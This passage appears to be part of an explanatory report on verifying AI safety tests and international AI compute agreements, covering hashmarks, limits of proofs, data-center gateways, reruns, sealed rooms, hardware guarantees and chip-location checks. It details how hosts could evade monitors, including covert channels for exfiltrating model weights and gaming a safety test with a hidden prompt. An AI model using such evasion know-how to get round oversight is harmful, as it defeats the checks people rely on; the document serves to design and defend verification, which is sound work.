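Hashes can also protect part of a test without a proof system. In 2023, Paul Bricman proposed "hashmarks" for tests on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. The evaluator publishes the questions but only hashes of the correct answers. A company runs the test itself, hashes each of its model's answers and compares them with the published hashes. The company doesn't have to show anyone its model, and a reader who doesn't know the answers can't look them up in the published test.

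The weakness is that anyone can hash guesses too. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four attempts. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, an ordinary computer can hash the whole list in well under a second. A slower hash that takes one second per attempt would increase this to just under three hours, which would hardly stop a determined attacker.

Mixing in a secret random number, as a commitment does, would not help, because everyone who takes the test needs that number to check their answers.

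Hashmarks are therefore safest when there are too many plausible answers to try, but the correct answer must also have only one possible wording. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" produce unrelated hashes, so a model's correct answer can be marked wrong. As models improve, the protection may weaken, because an attacker could use one to get a short list of likely answers and hash each of them. The questions also stay public, so a company can train its model to answer them.

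### What a valid proof cannot establish

Lim and Yong note that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". A company could commit to a cautious model, prove that it passed a safety test, and then serve customers a different one. Customers could catch this by demanding proofs for randomly chosen replies, but they could not detect a model that the company used only internally. The warhead protocol has the same gap, since it can show that ten objects match but not that the host has no eleventh warhead hidden elsewhere.

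The objects and data that go into a check also have to be genuine. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass every inspection. A company that keeps part of its prompt secret could, during the test, add an instruction to refuse all questions about weapons, and the proof would still be valid for the prompt it used. A proof about training can confirm that a company used the dataset it committed to, but it can't confirm that the dataset is free of leaked test questions unless someone has a reliable way to recognize them.

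Finally, the proof may establish the wrong fact. A model may really have scored 95 out of 100, but on a test too easy to reveal what it can do. A company could prove that a training run stayed below a legal limit on computing power, and the resulting model could still be dangerous.

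## Designs for verifying AI computing without seeing the work

A proof about one training run does not rule out undeclared work on the same chips. Designers of AI treaties therefore start from a broader task, in which a state must show that a data center ran only declared work, without revealing its models, data or customers. For example, two rivals might agree to keep running approved models for customers but stop training larger ones.

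Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. The verifier must check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centers. Most designs deal only with known data centers.

### What a verifier might ask for

| What the verifier asks for | What it helps establish | What else it discloses |
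|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The most computing the site could do | The size of the state's computing reserve |
| Location of chips | Whether declared chips have moved | Possible targets for an attack |
| Power use | Roughly how busy the chips are | When activity rises and, sometimes, the kind of work |
| All network traffic | What entered and left | Customers' prompts and answers, model files, software |
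| Hashes of the traffic | That nobody changed the record later | At most, how much traffic there was and when |
| Samples of the work | Whether the declared work really ran | The weights, code and prompts in each sample |

Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

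A chip count also puts an upper limit on the work a site can do. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The host lists what each chip did, and the verifier confirms 7.1 million of those chip-hours. The verifier then has to judge whether the other 100,000 would be enough to break the agreement.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why checking such a list with power meters is hard. The operator controls the chips' number formats, clock speeds and idle states, which all affect how much energy an operation takes, so one meter reading is consistent with several different amounts of computing. The analysis also has to assume that the declared work ran, which a meter can't confirm.

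Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text for customers but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. The verifier would need to inspect the cables but not the code, so it would learn little about the work. But training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

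### Rerunning random samples

A verifier can check what the chips did by having some of the work repeated. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a design that combines cryptographic commitments with a neutral data center that both sides oversee.

While the host's data center is working, special equipment hashes its data and sends the verifier only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host brings the matching data to the neutral data center. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the work and compare the results with the record. They also run any further tests the two sides have agreed on, and only the verdict leaves the building.

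The sample can be small. If a host has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them, however large the data center is. Rarer cheating is harder to catch, as it is with the proposed checks on training, so the two sides have to decide how much cheating would matter before they choose the sample size.

Repeating a computation is a useful check only if honest runs give the same result, and rounding in AI chips can change a model's output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that modern software for running models gives identical results when certain conditions are the same. The verifier therefore needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and how many requests were processed together. Only the number of requests changes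 from moment to moment, and the host can record it as a single number. The verifier can use different chips, because software can imitate the original chips' rounding, but the existing software for this is a slow proof of concept.

### A gateway that both sides can watch

The equipment that makes the hashes needs access to all the data that enters or leaves the data center. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for this purpose that neither side has to trust.

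The gateway first removes places where the host could hide a message. Some fields in each network packet's header hold arbitrary numbers that nobody would normally check, so the gateway overwrites them with random ones. Either side could hide a message in these new numbers if it chose them alone, so each side's equipment commits to a number before receiving the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message.

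The gateway then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fiber. A splitter, which is little more than fused strands of glass, gives the host a copy of the light in that fiber. The host can recalculate every hash and confirm that the verifier received only those hashes.

The verifier's device might still send signals through tiny variations in timing or brightness. To prevent this, the host's relay receives the hashes and resends them at fixed times. A second splitter lets the verifier's device check that the relay changed nothing.

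Some hidden channels would remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimated the capacity of these channels for a data center with 200,000 GPUs, assuming that all the GPUs were answering customers at full speed and that the host controlled every answer.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Time to send one terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice in the model's answers | 40 million bits per second | About 2.3 days |
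| Number of packets released every 10 milliseconds, if left free | 1,900 bits per second | About 130 years |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | About 20 million years |

The first estimate is based on an experiment in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues reran a model with 30 billion weights and found that less than 0.5 percent of the information its answers could carry was still available for a hidden message. That is about 0.1 bits per token, which adds up over the many tokens that 200,000 GPUs produce. Exact reruns would push the figure toward zero.

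The slower channels can't carry a model, but people running a secret research project may only need to report which of two experiments worked. Cankaya and colleagues think other checks inside the data center would have to catch such projects. Their gateway also doesn't limit messages hidden in incoming data, such as customers' prompts.

### Measuring what permitted work cannot explain

Because reruns will never match perfectly, a verifier could also measure the mismatch, as *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes (2026). All traffic from the host's computers passes through the verifier's device, called an interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier regularly picks an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

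The mismatch can be measured in bits of information. If the permitted computation gives the recorded token probability p, the token can carry log₂(1/p) bits that the computation does not explain.

| Probability the permitted computation gives the recorded token | Unexplained information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 1/151,936 (a pure guess among all tokens in one model's vocabulary) | About 17 bits |

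Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so even answers from permitted work would look unexplained. The host can avoid this by fixing the random numbers in advance, as in the reruns by Rinberg and colleagues. Results smuggled out from undeclared work would then appear as tokens that are unlikely under the permitted computation.

The proposal offers three ways to repeat the computation confidentially. The host's computers can do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier's computers can do it inside an enclosure the host controls, or the host can supply a zero-knowledge proof. In the first arrangement, the host must make sure the enclosure contains no hidden sensors. In the second, the verifier's computers read the host's secrets, so confidentiality depends on the host controlling what leaves the enclosure. A proof avoids both problems but takes much more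 computation. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but has no results yet.

### Three sets of computers instead of one trusted chip

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops these ideas into a whole system. Its author, Naci Cankaya, who also worked on the gateway, published it partly to have experts point out its mistakes. The system is meant to fit existing AI hardware, use parts already on sale and take weeks or months to install. It should add less than 10 percent, ideally less than 1 percent, to the hardware's cost.

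Cankaya considers it close to impossible to build a chip that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the circuit layout. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's system, both sides need to trust only optical parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

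A customer's question would pass through the system like this:

1. The question enters the data center and the model's answer leaves it through a monitored cable. A device on the cable hashes the passing data without interpreting them.
2. Both sides receive the hashes. The host checks them, stores the data and notes what each part was.
3. At some later time, the verifier picks this group of hashes and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the host's data center.
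4. The host supplies the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the work.
5. At least three small sets of computers, supplied by the host, the verifier and a third party, each check the data, repeat the computation and look for violations.
6. If they agree, both sides receive the verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Repeating a large model's work requires AI chips that are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Each side therefore runs the job on an ordinary AI chip supervised by a much simpler computer. The simple computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the output that the host claims, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it and can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

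A disagreement can leak information. If the verifier programmed its computers to give a wrong verdict, it would learn one bit about the host's data from the absence of a result. The two sides would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate.

The draft is much stricter about leaks from the sealed room than from the rest of the data center. It aims to limit hidden channels leading out of the main halls to less than a few thousand bits per second, on the view that most useful AI results are far larger. In the sealed room, the verifier's programmable computers handle weights and customers' data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

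With Harack's neutral data center, fewer sites would need guarding, but secrets would have to be sent there. Cankaya prefers a sealed room in every monitored data center, so that secrets never leave the host's premises, even in encrypted form. The host then has to protect many more rooms against the verifier.

An innocent fault can look like cheating, as in the proposed proofs of training. The draft warns against escalating over ambiguous evidence, citing the mistaken belief that Iraq possessed banned weapons. It leaves negotiators to decide how to investigate a mismatch.

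### Building the check into the hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, place a monitor called a "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip. It observes the chip and can report on its work or restrict it. For example, it could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip can connect to. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor, and may destroy the chip if someone tampers with it.

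*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers versions built into new hardware and others added to existing hardware, including one that repurposes a server's network card. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought companies could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

This design needs to disclose very little, because the raw data can stay inside the enclosure. But both sides have to trust the guarantee processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that suspicious states may reject any existing design, even a published one. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

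One remedy is for the rivals to design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Another is to use two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection, so each side might build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a second set of parts might raise the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

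International inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If an attacker had sabotaged 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one about 63 percent of the time. That is a useful deterrent against secret training, which needs many chips. But one sabotaged device may be enough to steal a model, and this sampling would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it.

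Cankaya advises researchers to give such processors low priority, while Aarne and Petrie think rivals could come to trust them with enough time and cooperation. They differ less on the version with two processors, which relies on cross-checking much as Cankaya's sealed room does. The remaining difference is that a FlexHEG may also be able to stop the chip from working. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could hide a flaw in that mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

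### How close these designs are to working

Baker and colleagues argue that states should not rely on any single design. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips do | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
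| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns | Could fit existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie without detection |
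| Intelligence agencies | May not need the host's consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers are the most readily available, but they offer the least control over what leaks. An engineer who reports a secret training run may also describe how the model works. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblower programs to be narrow in scope and not public.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". Their plan combines simple monitoring hardware in each data center with a mutually verified data center for the confidential analysis. They expect only limited progress on checking AI in weapons, which move around and which governments are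 least willing to open.

Baker and colleagues say that states could "eventually" verify compliance, but warn that someone could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The Oxford group takes on a harder task, because it assumes that cheats could spread training over small data centers, yet it is more optimistic about dates. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so the two groups aren't fully independent. Neither had a complete system to test, so their conclusions are expert judgments about engineering that others still have to do.

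Some of that engineering has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering company Amodo describes two projects under way in 2026, its own and one by the startup Lucid Computing.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reruns of a model's answers | Successful experiments, and a software imitation of chip rounding for a small model | Efficient software for large-scale use |
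| Removal of hidden messages from network headers | A network switch that researchers reprogrammed for the job | A fixed-function device suited to a treaty |
| Gateway that both sides can watch | A simulation that handled 39 million bits per second | Hardware for a typical link of 100 billion bits per second |
| Recording and rerunning work on real servers | A pilot that Amodo is building on one rack of Nvidia H200s | A trial across a data center |
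| Tests against attackers | Lucid's racks of H100 servers, which a government-funded team attacks | Tests of a complete treaty system |
| Sealed room with three sets of computers | Related devices from nuclear inspection and computer security | The room itself |

Nobody has yet shown a complete system working across a data center. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months, so the hardware is lacking partly because people have spent so little on it. Harack thinks existing enclaves protect commercial secrets well enough to start with. But he says it might be "foolhardy" to rely on them against the United States or China, and the cheap physical attacks of 2025 support his caution.

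### Checking where chips are

Governments may first adopt a much simpler check, which verifies where AI chips end up. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Congress is considering whether to require exporters to do this check. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, says large-scale smuggling is undermining the restrictions. Nvidia disputes the scale, and called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after reports of banned chips in China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

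A chip can give evidence of its location through the speed of its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometers, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away.

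The method is coarse because real signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, cables take detours, and network equipment adds delays. A chip 200 kilometers away might take 4 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it was within 600 kilometers of the server. Each extra millisecond widens that radius by 150 kilometers. Several servers can narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap, but they could hardly distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one across the border in Shenzhen. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, since a busy network can also delay replies.

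This coarseness helps to protect the owner. Scher and Thiergart see it as an advantage that the check might reveal only a chip's general location, which would be of little use for aiming a missile. They identify the private key as the main weakness. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a computer near the server, and that computer would answer in the chip's place while the chip ran in another country.

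The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would allow inspections, company statements or location signals, with signals the toughest option. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to choose such a mechanism and require it on exported chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could have time to move chips back. In mid-November 2026 the bill was still under negotiation as part of the annual defense bill, with a final text expected in December.

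The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately reacted with "Yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that, according to Foster, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

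Nvidia's public objection is more about security than feasibility. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in "kill switch" or backdoor would help hackers and hostile governments, because anyone who found it could use it. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government, in which researchers found flaws. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls. *Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026) presents Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software as an alternative to a tracking beacon in the chip.

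On July 31, 2025, a few days before Reber wrote, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

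The regulator's suspicion is still reasonable in principle, because a buyer who can't inspect the chip's internal software can't confirm that the location check does nothing else, or that a later update won't add a way to switch the chip off. The check itself needs only a key and a way to reply, and it gives the other side no control over the chip. American supporters of the bill can just as reasonably answer that a reply to a random number reveals no customer data. Satisfying both sides would require letting the buyer examine the mechanism without being able to extract the key.

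### The verifier's equipment beside the secrets

The larger designs have the same problem. The gateway may handle decrypted traffic, the sealed room holds models and customers' data, and a guarantee processor can read a chip's memory. The host will want to take such equipment apart before letting it in. But a host that knows the equipment in every detail can also build a copy and secretly practice attacking it, as Cankaya concedes in the working draft.

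He answers that a state secretly breaking a treaty has to succeed every time, because a single failed attack could expose it. The verifier can therefore add several imperfect defenses and check them at random. For example, either side could remove an optical part without warning and send it to a laboratory.

The splitters also reduce how much the host needs to inspect. The host doesn't have to know whether the verifier's hashing chip can be trusted, because it receives a copy of everything the chip sends. This works well for hashes, which the host can calculate itself. It also leaves the verifier one secret, its choice of records, which the host never needs to see in advance.

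Secret tests are harder to accommodate. Harack notes that a treaty verifier may need to keep the content of its tests secret for the same reasons as any AI evaluator. The Oxford report lists "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among its best practices. In Cankaya's sealed room, however, the host's computers must produce the same verdict as the verifier's, so they must run the same test. The host would probably also insist on reading any program that handles its secrets.

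The timing of a test can make up for some of this. The verifier can write a new test months after the host has committed to its records and can no longer change them. The host can still use what it learns to disguise future work, so the verifier would need to keep writing new tests.
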